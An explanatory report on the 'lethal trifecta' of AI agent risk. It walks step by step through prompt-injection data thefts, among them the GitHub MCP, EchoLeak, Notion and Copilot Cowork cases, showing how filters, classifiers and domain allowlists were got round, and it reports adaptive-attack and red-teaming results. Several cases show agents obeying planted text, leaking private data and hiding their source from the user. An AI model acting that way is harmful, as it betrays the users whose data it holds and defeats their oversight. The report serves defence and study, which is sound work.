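# The lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted input and external communication

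## AI agents, prompt injection and the origin of the phrase

The lethal trifecta is the combination, in a single AI agent, of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Simon Willison, an open-source software developer who writes about language models, named it in May 2025. He argued that an attacker who can get text in front of such an agent can make it collect private data and send that data out, without breaking into anything. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reported that in September 2026 security staff at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and a fellow of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advised companies not to let one agent hold all three capabilities.

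### Agents and what they read

A language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot open a file or send a message. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email, files or a browser, to carry out tasks for a user. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

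Ordinary software passes the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model writes a tool call, such as a search of the inbox for a flight booking. The software runs the search and adds the results to the text the model has already received. The model then reads the longer text and writes either another tool call or an answer. Every email, web page or file the agent opens therefore ends up in the same text as the user's request.

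Some of that content arrives through retrieval, in which software looks up stored text and adds it to the model's input. Typically it searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the user's question, then combines them with the question in one prompt. Willison describes a harmless accident caused by retrieval in his series *Prompt injection*. Someone built a demonstration chatbot on the documentation of one of his programs and asked it for the meaning of life. It answered as a witty gerbil because the search's closest match was a passage in the release notes containing a sample command that told a model to play a gerbil, and the model followed it.

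Agents increasingly get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models that Anthropic launched in November 2024. A developer writes an MCP server, a program that offers a set of tools, and any application that supports the standard can use it. In December 2025, when Anthropic gave the protocol to a fund under the Linux Foundation, the Model Context Protocol project (2025) counted more than 97 million monthly downloads of its development kits and 10,000 active servers. Users can combine servers from different sources. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, objects that this leaves security decisions to end users, who may combine all three properties without knowing that the combination matters.

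### One sequence of tokens

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are fragments about the size of a short word. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the results of earlier tool calls and the model's own reasoning are all part of the same sequence. Developers insert tags that mark which text came from the user and which came from a tool, and they train models to follow the user's instructions and treat tool results only as information. The tags are also part of the sequence, and nothing outside the model enforces them.

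Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older software weakness that engineers learned to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types database code into a web form, and a careless program pastes it into a command that the database runs. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never executes the input. In 2022 Willison hoped for an equivalent for language models, but by April 2023 he had concluded that this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He writes that a database handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model uses all its input to predict the next token. He calls the model an "inherently confusable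 deputy", meaning a component with its own privileges that an outsider can persuade it to misuse.

Experiments by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* support that account. The researchers wrapped text written by users in the tags for tool output and measured how models internally represented its source. In four open-weight models, the internal signal still marked it as user text with a probability of 76 to 88%, so the signal depended more on how the text sounded than on its label. The researchers then made 1,000 attempts to have an agent upload a secret file, keeping the command fixed and varying only the words around it. The success rate rose from 2% where the command registered least as the user's to 70% where it registered most. The internal measurements cover only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it remains unclear how far the largest commercial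 models share the weakness.

Models do ignore many injected instructions. In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, a plain command injected into a web page succeeded against most models in at most 2% of attempts. When the researchers added a passage imitating the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to 56–70%. A model that resists familiar attacks can therefore still fail often against a new one. Newer products do better. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in summer 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of its models running in the automatic mode of Claude Code, its programming agent. Willison, who reports the result in his posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”, wants more independent confirmation before he treats the problem as solved.

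### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, was asked to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore that task and print something else, and GPT-3 followed it even when the prompt warned about such tricks. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack after SQL injection because in both, a program joins trusted instructions and untrusted input in one string. He says he named the vulnerability but did not discover it.

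Many people use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, which is an attempt to get past a model's safety training, for example to obtain a recipe for napalm. Willison uses the term only for attacks on applications that combine trusted and untrusted text. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the model's maker, while a prompt injection makes an application act against its user. The distinction matters when buying protection, because a filter trained on jailbreaks may block the napalm request but let through an email with a request for the assistant to forward the latest sales figures, since nothing in that email is offensive or unusual. The categories overlap, and attackers can use jailbreaking techniques to break a defence against prompt injection.

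Goodside's examples were direct injections, in which the attacker types the input. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text where the application is likely to pick it up, without ever touching the application itself. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, February 2023) described this form and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chatbot and against code-completion tools. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve the candidate. Indirect injection is the form that threatens agents, and in that setting "prompt injection" usually means text from an outsider that the model reads as content but follows as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) likewise defines the attack as involving a third party who is neither the user nor the AI.

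### How the phrase arose

Willison had been collecting cases of data theft by prompt injection for two years before he named the pattern. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists fourteen products affected between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Grok. A common method was to make the chatbot display an image whose web address contained the stolen text. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it sent the text to the attacker's server. Vendors promptly fixed nearly all of these flaws, usually by blocking the route the data had taken rather than by making the model harder to fool.

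On 23 May 2025 Willison wrote about another case, in GitLab Duo, the chatbot of the code-hosting service GitLab. Omer Mayraz had hidden instructions in the source code of a public project. When a user asked Duo about the project, Duo fetched a private code change and leaked it through an image address. Willison listed the three ingredients in that post and remarked how often he had seen them together, but did not name the combination. Three days later, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, he described another example, involving GitHub, and called the combination "the lethal trifecta for prompt injection". He published the general statement on 16 June.

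A change in wording between May and June made the idea more useful. In May the ingredients were private data, "malicious instructions" and the ability to "exfiltrate", that is, to move private data out to an attacker. The last two describe an attack already under way. The June version replaced them with untrusted content and external communication, which are properties of the agent that a user can check for before an attack.

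Willison also chose the name deliberately. He thought "prompt injection" had lost its meaning because people guessed at a definition instead of looking it up. They can't guess what "lethal trifecta" means, so they have to ask what the three things are. He later learned that the reasoning behind the trifecta had a precedent. Since 2019, the developers of Google's Chromium browser have followed a "Rule of 2", under which code may combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In October 2025, Meta drew on both ideas for its Agents Rule of Two.

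### The GitHub exploit step by step

GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone with an account can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository that accepts issues. A pull request is a proposed change to a repository's contents, and anyone can read one on a public repository. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read issues, read any repositories its user has given it access to, and create pull requests.

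On 26 May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the Zurich security company Invariant Labs published an attack on this arrangement in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. They set up a demonstration account with a public repository, which held a small Pacman game, and several private ones with personal information. The agent was Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model.

| Step | What happens | Property in use |
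|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker files an issue on the public repository. It complains that the project's author deserves more recognition and asks for details about the author, and a list of the author's other repositories, to go into the project's description. | None yet |
| 2 | The user asks the agent to look at the open issues, and the agent reads the attacker's text. | Untrusted content |
| 3 | The agent treats the text as a request and reads the user's private repositories. | Private data |
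| 4 | The agent writes what it has found into a pull request on the public repository. | External communication |
| 5 | The attacker opens the pull request, as any visitor could. | None: the data is already public |

The pull request disclosed the names of private repositories, the user's salary, and their plan to move to South America. In a reply that Willison reproduces, the agent addressed the account that had filed the issue, not the user, and reported that it had dealt with the request for author recognition.

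The server had permission for every action it took, and Invariant Labs stressed that the fault lay in the architecture, not in GitHub's code. The user could have intervened, because Claude Desktop by default asks for confirmation of each tool call. But many users choose "Always Allow", and even those who don't may stop reading the prompts, a problem that DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* calls confirmation fatigue. Willison had earlier worried that users would assemble the trifecta from several servers, but in this case a single official server supplied all three parts.

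The exploit is limited as evidence. The researchers demonstrated it on accounts they controlled and gave no success rate, and their company was selling tools against this kind of attack. The demonstration shows that the sequence can run from end to end with a leading model of the time and an unsophisticated text, but not how often it would run or whether criminals were using it. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection in significant numbers.

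In December 2025, GitHub changed the server to remove invisible characters and other hidden text by default, and added an optional lockdown mode that withholds public issues and comments by people who can't change the repository (GitHub, 2025). The default filter would not have stopped Milanta and Beurer-Kellner, because the text of their issue was visible. Lockdown mode addresses their attack directly, but it also hides outsiders' bug reports from the agent, and those reports are much of the reason for having public issues.

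### Two questions about the framing

The pull request in step 4 carried private data to the attacker. It was also public text that somebody else's agent might later read. If the injected instruction had told the agent to copy the instruction into the pull request, the next agent to read it could have been attacked too. Does an attack that spreads this way need only the three properties, or does it also need write access to content that other agents read?

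According to Help Net Security, keeping any one component from having all three capabilities removes most of the risk of an agent leaking data. Willison applies the trifecta only to data theft. An agent that can delete files or spend money may do serious harm on an attacker's instructions without leaking anything. Many users also want an agent because it has all three capabilities. An email assistant, for example, has to read private messages, accept messages from strangers, and send replies.

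## What counts as private data, untrusted content and external communication

An email assistant clearly has all three properties. In other agents, at least one is easy to miss. A chatbot without an email tool may still be able to send data out, and a company's internal ticket system may be full of text written by strangers.

Private data is anything the agent can read that an attacker wants to read but cannot. Untrusted content is any text or image reaching the model that an attacker could have written or altered. External communication is any channel through which the agent's actions or output can carry information to an attacker. All three definitions depend on who the attacker is. A salary table is private data if the attacker is a stranger or a junior colleague, but not if the attacker runs the payroll and can already read it.

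### Competing versions of the trifecta

These definitions follow the list Willison published in June 2025, but some security writers use the name for other sets of three. In September 2025 the security company CodeIntegrity published an attack on Notion, a service for shared notes and documents, and described the trifecta as LLM agents, tool access and long-term memory. The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) repeated that version. A Hacker News commenter, furyofantares, objected in *Hidden risk in Notion 3.0 AI agents* that those three things are not the trifecta, although the attack did involve the real trifecta.

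*Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), by the database company Supabase, gives Willison's list correctly but then restates it "in technical terms" as a model that interprets natural language, autonomous tool calling, and access to private data. According to TechTarget's *The agentic AI 'lethal trifecta'*, the field has no agreed definition and analysts often pick their own three properties. The alternatives it lists include the ability to reconfigure other systems, unpredictable running costs and superhuman persuasiveness.

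Which three conditions define the trifecta affects what a company would do about the risk. Under CodeIntegrity's version, switching off an agent's long-term memory should remove the danger, but the attack on Notion needed only one uploaded file and one request. Supabase's version drops both untrusted content and external communication, so an agent that reads payroll records would count as dangerous even if it never sees an outsider's text and can't send anything out. This report uses "lethal trifecta" in Willison's sense.

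### Private data

An agent can read whatever its permissions allow, which is often much more than its task requires. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, lists six places where an agent finds sensitive data: databases, files, document collections prepared for retrieval, outside tools, its own memory, and messages from other agents. The survey adds that the names of a database's tables and columns can be sensitive, because they show what an organisation records about people. The GitHub exploit similarly disclosed the names of private repositories.

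Chat memory counts as private data. Some chatbots store facts from past conversations and load them into new ones, so an attacker may be able to steal private data even from a user who has connected no mailbox or files. In July 2026 Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul on Anthropic's Claude chatbot, in which a website obtained the user's name, home city and employer from Claude's memory.

Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, count as private data even if the agent handles no personal information, because a thief can use them later without the agent's help. The security company PromptArmor demonstrated such a theft in November 2025 against Antigravity, Google's programming environment. A web page posing as a technical guide led the agent to collect the user's keys for Amazon's cloud. The keys were in a file that the project excluded from its shared code, and by default Antigravity's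 file-reading tools can't open such files. When those tools failed, the agent read the file with a terminal command. An agent may therefore still be able to read a file that one of its tools is blocked from opening.

Private data also includes data that the agent holds for only one session, such as a document the user uploads to a single chat, a database row the agent fetches to answer one question, or the user's name if the software inserts it at the start of every conversation. An attacker can steal this data during the session, even if the software deletes it when the session ends.

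An agent that reads only public web pages and invented test records has no access to private data. For that reason, Supabase recommends connecting agents to test databases or anonymised copies. But the company acknowledges that many people who build software with AI have no separate test database, so their agents work on live customer data.

### Untrusted content

Whether content counts as untrusted depends on who could have written or changed it, which may not be obvious from the system that delivers it. Jira, a tracker in which developers record their work, usually requires a company login, so its contents look internal. But many companies connect it to Zendesk, a customer support service, so that each incoming support email automatically becomes a Jira ticket. In August 2025 Zenity Labs used this route to attack Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. When a developer asked Cursor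 about the ticket, the agent read a stranger's email. In September 2025 Noma Security got instructions into the sales software Salesforce through a form that any visitor to a company's website can fill in.

Cursor's makers replied to Zenity that users should connect only to sources with trusted content. Willison thinks following this advice is difficult because attackers have so many ways in. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* gives examples for one office agent, including incoming emails and chat messages from guests outside the company. An employee's own report also becomes untrusted content if it quotes a customer's message in full, or if an outside partner can edit the file.

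These attacks often use hidden text. In the Notion case the instructions were in white letters on the white background of a PDF, and in the Antigravity case they were in type one pixel high. A person looking at the page sees nothing, but software that extracts the text usually ignores its colour and size. Hiding the text makes the user less likely to notice the attack, but visible text from the same source is just as untrusted, and the text of the GitHub issue was fully visible.

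Tool descriptions can be a less obvious source of untrusted content. A model reads a description of each tool to decide which one to call, and for tools on an MCP server, the server's developer writes those descriptions. If the developer is unknown, the model therefore reads text from an outsider before any tool has run. Notion advises customers to add only external servers they trust and to remove unnecessary tools, especially ones with unclear descriptions.

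Skill files raise a similar problem. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent uses for a particular task, and people download skills that others have written. Developers train models to treat web pages only as information, but a skill is useless unless the agent follows its instructions. An attacker who adds five lines to a popular skill has therefore put them in a file that the agent is meant to follow.

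Material that only trusted people could have written doesn't count as untrusted content, even if it is wrong. If an agent follows a colleague's outdated instructions, any harm is accidental. But the colleague's material does count as untrusted if the agent can read data that the colleague can't access and might want.

### External communication

Willison describes the ways a tool could pass data out as "almost limitless". A web address can contain almost any text, and the server that receives a request can record the whole address. Data can therefore leave whenever an agent can make up an address and something then requests it, even if the request is only meant to fetch a page. This means read-only web access counts as external communication.

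Image addresses, which leaked data from GitLab Duo, can also leak it from a chatbot that can only write answers, because the user's browser requests the image. Links work the same way, but the user has to click them. Many products therefore load images only from approved domains. Salesforce had this restriction when Noma Security attacked it, but one approved domain had expired, so the researchers registered it and received the data.

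A web search query can count as external communication. Willison's *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents* describes an attack that Abi Raghuram of CodeIntegrity published the day after Notion released its new agents. A user uploads a PDF that looks like a customer feedback report and asks for a summary. The PDF contains hidden instructions for the agent to find the client list, join the company names and annual revenue figures into one string, and add that string to a web address. The agent then passes the address to its search tool. Notion's tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so the attacker's server received the list. If the tool had accepted only search terms, the query would have gone to a search provider, where this attacker could not have read it. The agent was running Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model at the time.

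In *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft*, Schneier (2025) quotes Willison's three properties and says they are "basically the point of AI agents". Notion responded within days by improving its detection of injected text and requiring users to approve suspicious or model-generated links. Approval helps only if no data leaves before the user answers. In a later test by PromptArmor, Notion AI warned about an untrusted address and asked for permission, but the contents of a hiring document had already leaked. Notion closed PromptArmor's report as "Not Applicable".

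An agent can leak private data without sending a request to an attacker's server. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, reports such a scenario from General Analysis. A company's customer files a support ticket containing instructions. A developer asks Cursor, which is connected to the company's Supabase database, to list the latest tickets. The agent reads the instructions, copies the contents of a private table of access tokens, and adds them to the ticket as a new message, which the customer then reads. A firewall that watches for unusual outgoing traffic would not catch this, because the agent writes only to the company's own database.

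General Analysis gave the agent an administrative role that is exempt from the database's rules about who may see which rows. Supabase says its MCP server does not bypass those rules, but acknowledges that the server may operate with higher privileges, as it did here. It also says no customer has reported a leak by this route. In read-only mode the agent cannot write the reply, so it cannot leak data that way, but it can still use any other tool in the session that can send data.

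According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, asks permission before sending an email or posting a message in Teams, the company's chat service. But PromptArmor found in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) that the agent sent messages to its own user without approval, and that users could not change this. This exception looks harmless because the user is entitled to see everything in the message.

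In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user had installed a skill file in which five of the 81 lines were malicious, and asked the agent to review the week's work. The agent obtained "pre-authenticated" links to the user's recent files, which let anyone with a link download the file without logging in. It then sent the user a Teams message containing images whose addresses included the links. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images, and the attacker's server received the links.

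The attack worked in all five trials. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked more documents than the default setting, which switched between that model and a smaller one, because it searched more thoroughly. Five trials by a company that sells protection can't establish a reliable success rate, but they show that an approval rule based on the recipient can miss what happens when the message is displayed.

**An approved domain** is safe only if attackers cannot read what the agent sends there. By default, Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only a short list of domains, including Anthropic's own. In January 2026, PromptArmor gave the agent an attacker's Anthropic account key and had it upload the user's files to that account. Antigravity's default list included a public service that lets anyone record incoming web requests.

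Paul's attack on Claude's memory is the hardest of these cases to recognise, because Claude never made up an address. Anthropic had limited the fetching tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's details by following the links in sequence. The site supplied every address, and the order in which Claude followed them revealed the private information. Each choice among 26 links can convey up to log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits, so a name takes only a few steps. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

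An agent can communicate externally if an attacker can observe anything that varies with the private data, such as a message, a web request or the order in which the agent visits pages. A file that only the user will read does not count as external communication, provided that opening it sends no request to an outside server.

### EchoLeak, from incoming email to outgoing request

EchoLeak is an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and Teams chats. The attacker needs only an employee's email address. Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, built a working version in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack passed each of Microsoft's safeguards.

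1. **The email arrives, and the injection classifier lets it through.** Microsoft used a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injections, to keep them away from the model. The researchers wrote their instructions as if to the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot. Ravia blames a shortage of training examples, since an injection can be about any subject and in any tone or language.

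2. **Copilot retrieves the email.** The model sees an email only if the retrieval software selects it as relevant to the user's question. Such software commonly represents each passage as a point in a mathematical space and picks the points nearest to the question. A short email would be near very few questions. The researchers therefore sent a long one, which the software would split into many passages, and began each part with a different workplace topic, such as leave of absence or the induction of new staff. Each part repeated the instructions.

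3. **The model selects the data.** The email and the user's internal documents are now in the same sequence of tokens. The instructions tell the model to take the most sensitive information it can see and put it in a web address.

4. **The link filter misses the address.** Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers. Markdown, the notation it used for formatting, has more than one way to write a link, and the filter recognised only the commonest. A less common form, which gives the address on a separate line, survived. At this stage the user still had to click.

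5. **The image filter has the same gap.** The researchers replaced the link with an image written in the same less common form. The browser would now request the address without a click.

6. **The browser's list of approved domains includes a relay.** A content security policy, which tells a browser where a page may load images from, blocked the attacker's server. But the policy allowed Microsoft's own services. The researchers first found a SharePoint address that would fetch any other address on request, but it worked only if the user accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams address did the same without an invitation. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams passed the request, with the stolen data in it, to the attacker.

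7. **Copilot does not name its source.** Copilot normally refers to the documents behind an answer, which could have alerted the user to the strange email. The email asked the reader not to mention it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot complied.

Ravia calls the third step an "LLM scope violation", because an email from outside the company should not be able to direct the model to the company's internal data. Willison thinks a new term is unnecessary, because he regards this as ordinary prompt injection.

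"Zero-click" means the user does not have to open the email or click on anything. The user still has to ask Copilot a question that causes it to retrieve the email. Ravia reports that this happened for various topics but gives no rate, and Aim Labs did not know how Copilot's retrieval worked. The attack could take anything in the model's context at that moment, including the chat history and any documents Copilot had fetched.

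*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the full repair to May 2025, a month before the public announcement. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (GCVE, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025). The main difference is that Microsoft judged the damage to extend beyond the vulnerable component.

Microsoft said nobody had exploited the EchoLeak flaw in the wild, as SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported, so the only known thefts were the researchers' own tests. Other researchers had already demonstrated leaks from more than a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate when they call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. EchoLeak did go further than the earlier leaks, because an ordinary question was enough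 to trigger it and because it got past several safeguards that companies regarded as good practice.

A year later, a similar weakness turned up in the same product. CERT.UG's *Microsoft 365 Copilot "SearchLeak" One-Click Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection Now Patched* describes an attack, disclosed by Varonis Threat Labs in June 2026, in which the user had to click a Microsoft 365 link containing the instructions. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Copilot neutralised dangerous images only after it had finished writing an answer, so the browser could request an image while the text was still appearing. The request went to Bing's image search, an approved Microsoft service that would fetch any address it received. The earlier fix to the Teams relay had left this second route open. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* states that the company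 has fully mitigated the flaw.

### The "Silent Egress" experiments

Demonstrations such as EchoLeak rarely come with a success rate. In *Silent Egress* ("egress" means outgoing network traffic), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) measured one for a simple agent in a laboratory. They studied agents that automatically fetch any web page the user mentions and add its title, description and text to the model's input. The description is part of the page's code, so the user may never see it.

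The agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, and had a tool for making web requests. The researchers placed a secret, such as an access key, directly in the agent's context. The user always asked the agent to summarise a page. The page contained an instruction, presented as a routine check, to send the secret to an outside address, where a server recorded what arrived.

The researchers tested the instruction in four places: the page's title, description, body and link text. The agent reached the page either directly or through a chain of redirects, and the instruction asked for the secret either whole or in four fragments. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

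| Instruction | Runs | Runs in which the agent contacted the attacker's server |
|---|---|---|
| Send the secret in one request | 240 | 238 (99%) |
| Send the secret in four fragments | 240 | 185 (77%) |
| All attacks | 480 | 423 (88%) |
| Harmless page, for comparison | 120 | 0 |

The successful attacks leaked the secret in a web request that the user never saw. In 95% of them, the agent's final answer was a harmless summary, so someone who checked only the answers would have missed nearly all the leaks.

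Splitting the secret across requests made each one look less suspicious but made the attack less reliable. The table counts a run as a success if any request reached the server, so in some of the 185 runs the attacker may have received only part of the secret. The measurements of what each request contained are less trustworthy. Lan and colleagues report that sensitive data appeared in the first request in 26% of the split runs but within the first three requests in only 16%, although by their definition the second figure cannot be lower than the first.

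They also tested defences against one version of the attack, with 30 runs for each. A standing instruction never to obey web content reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 67%. Tagging web content as untrusted, which Reddy and Gujral suggest after EchoLeak, made no difference on its own. A list of approved domains stopped every leak, although the agent still tried to contact the attacker each time. In that test, the attacker's domain was clearly not on the list, and the attack used no relay like the one in Teams.

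The 88% figure should not be applied to commercial products. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their setup favoured the attacker: the secret was already in view, the standing instructions were minimal, and they tested only one small model. They suspect, but did not test, that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The summer 2026 results for Claude Code suggest that a well-defended product can resist attacks far better.

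## Whether the three properties are enough, and whether all three are needed

The claim that an attacker can steal data from an agent with all three properties rests on four premises:

1. The attacker's text reaches the model.
2. The model obeys it.
3. The agent can read the data.
4. The data can leave.

If all four premises hold, the theft succeeds. Untrusted content supplies the first, access to private data the third, and external communication the fourth. None of the three properties supplies the second. An owner can check for the properties in the agent's settings and connections, but can only estimate how the model will react to text that nobody has written yet.

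An attack on an agent with all three properties does not always succeed. The EchoLeak email did nothing until Copilot's search selected it, and a list of approved domains stopped the leaks in one "Silent Egress" test. But attackers can often work around such obstacles, as Aim Labs did with EchoLeak. The assumption that the model will obey injected instructions deserves the most scrutiny, because AI companies are trying to train models not to obey them. If they succeeded completely, an agent could have all three properties and still be safe from prompt injection.

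The strong version of the second premise is that the model follows any instruction it reads. This is false of current models, most of which ignored the plain command that Ye and colleagues injected into a web page. The argument needs only a weaker version, that the attacker can find some text the model will follow, because the attacker chooses the text and can discard drafts that fail. One working attack is enough to prove the weaker version, but it is hard to refute, because another attack might work even after many have failed.

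### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried to defeat twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaking. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing with a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program. Nasr and colleagues instead designed their attacks for each specific defence.

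In all their attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposed candidate texts, scored how close each came to success, and revised the best ones. Three of the attacks automated this, using gradients (calculations of how small changes to the input affect the output), reinforcement learning, or a search in which a language model rewrote the promising candidates. In the fourth, people did it in an online competition with more than 500 participants.

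The attacks broke all twelve defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols and tells the model to pay attention to it, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The human competitors found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

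In one of the attacks that defeated the Prompt Sandwiching defence, the injected text presented the attacker's task as a formality that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Reminding the model of the user's request does not help against this, because the model is still trying to fulfil that request.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker large amounts of computing power and, in some settings, access to the model's internal workings. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, and did not try to measure the effort required. A stranger who emails an AI office assistant usually sees neither the model's internal workings nor its replies. The researchers also tested each defence alone, while commercial products combine several. Their results therefore support the weak version of the second premise without showing how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.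 The results also make a low attack success rate hard to interpret unless the testers adapted their attacks to the defence.

### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI published such a test of its own models. GPT-Red is a language model that the company trained to write prompt injections and keeps for internal use. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which it attacks a group of other models while they are also learning. GPT-Red earns a reward when an injection works, and the defending models earn one when they resist it and finish the user's task. As the defenders learn to resist the old attacks, GPT-Red has to find new ones. OpenAI used roughly as much computing power on this training as on the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

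The researchers limited GPT-Red to changes a real outsider might be able to make. It could alter either one tool result, such as an email or a search result, or a few unimportant files, but not the user's own instruction files. Before submitting an attack, it could test a limited number of drafts on the defender and see the results. It often also saw the probabilities the defender assigned to each token, which an outsider attacking a finished product normally would not see.

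OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), compares the system with human testers on scenarios copied from a public competition. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. But part of the gap comes from being able to test attacks on the defender. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it couldn't test its attacks and did much better when it could. They also caution that humans may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

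An early version of GPT-Red independently found the trick that Ye and colleagues used, which is to imitate the target model's own reasoning. In OpenAI's tests of direct injections, the trick succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.1 substantially to resist injections, but not against an automated attacker this strong. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, the trick's success rate fell below 10%.

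The published failure rates for GPT-5.6 depend heavily on which attacks the testers chose:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Recorded attacks by human competitors | 0%, after the researchers corrected one grading error |
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| Indirect injections by GPT-Red | 3.77% |
| Especially strong attacks and unfamiliar task types, kept out of training | From 11% to just under 50% |

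TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the exact rate for indirect injections, and slightly lower rates for two sibling models, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* rounds Sol's rate to 3.8% and notes that many injections would still succeed over hundreds or thousands of attempts. The last row of the table probably overstates the model's weakness, because Wallace and colleagues kept the most effective attacks for it and acknowledge that grading errors and ambiguous tasks can make a perfect score impossible. They also ran the indirect tests without the additional safeguards used in OpenAI's products.

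Attackers' success rates have fallen since. Indirect injections succeeded 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Gray Swan, which tests AI systems by attacking them, also tried 1,810 attacks collected in its competitions. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% against Sol.

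Anthropic's models have improved too. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. A summary of Anthropic's report by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

Percentages from different tests cannot be compared to show a trend. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that none of 200 attack attempts against the older Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding environment. Anthropic's later tests of Opus 4.8 found a higher success rate, either because the tests had become harder or because the newer model was easier to fool. The published rates are not enough to determine which.

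### Low success rates over many attempts

Willison responds to rates like these by saying that in application security "99% is a failing grade". An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

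| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra, indirect injections) | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injections) | 32% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Attempts are rarely independent, however. Suppose one agent has a 1% chance of obeying any injection it reads, while another always obeys one kind of injection in a hundred and never obeys the rest. Both fail 1% of the time on average. But repeating an injection a hundred times gives the attacker a 63% chance against the first agent and only a 1% chance against the second, where an injection that fails once will fail every time.

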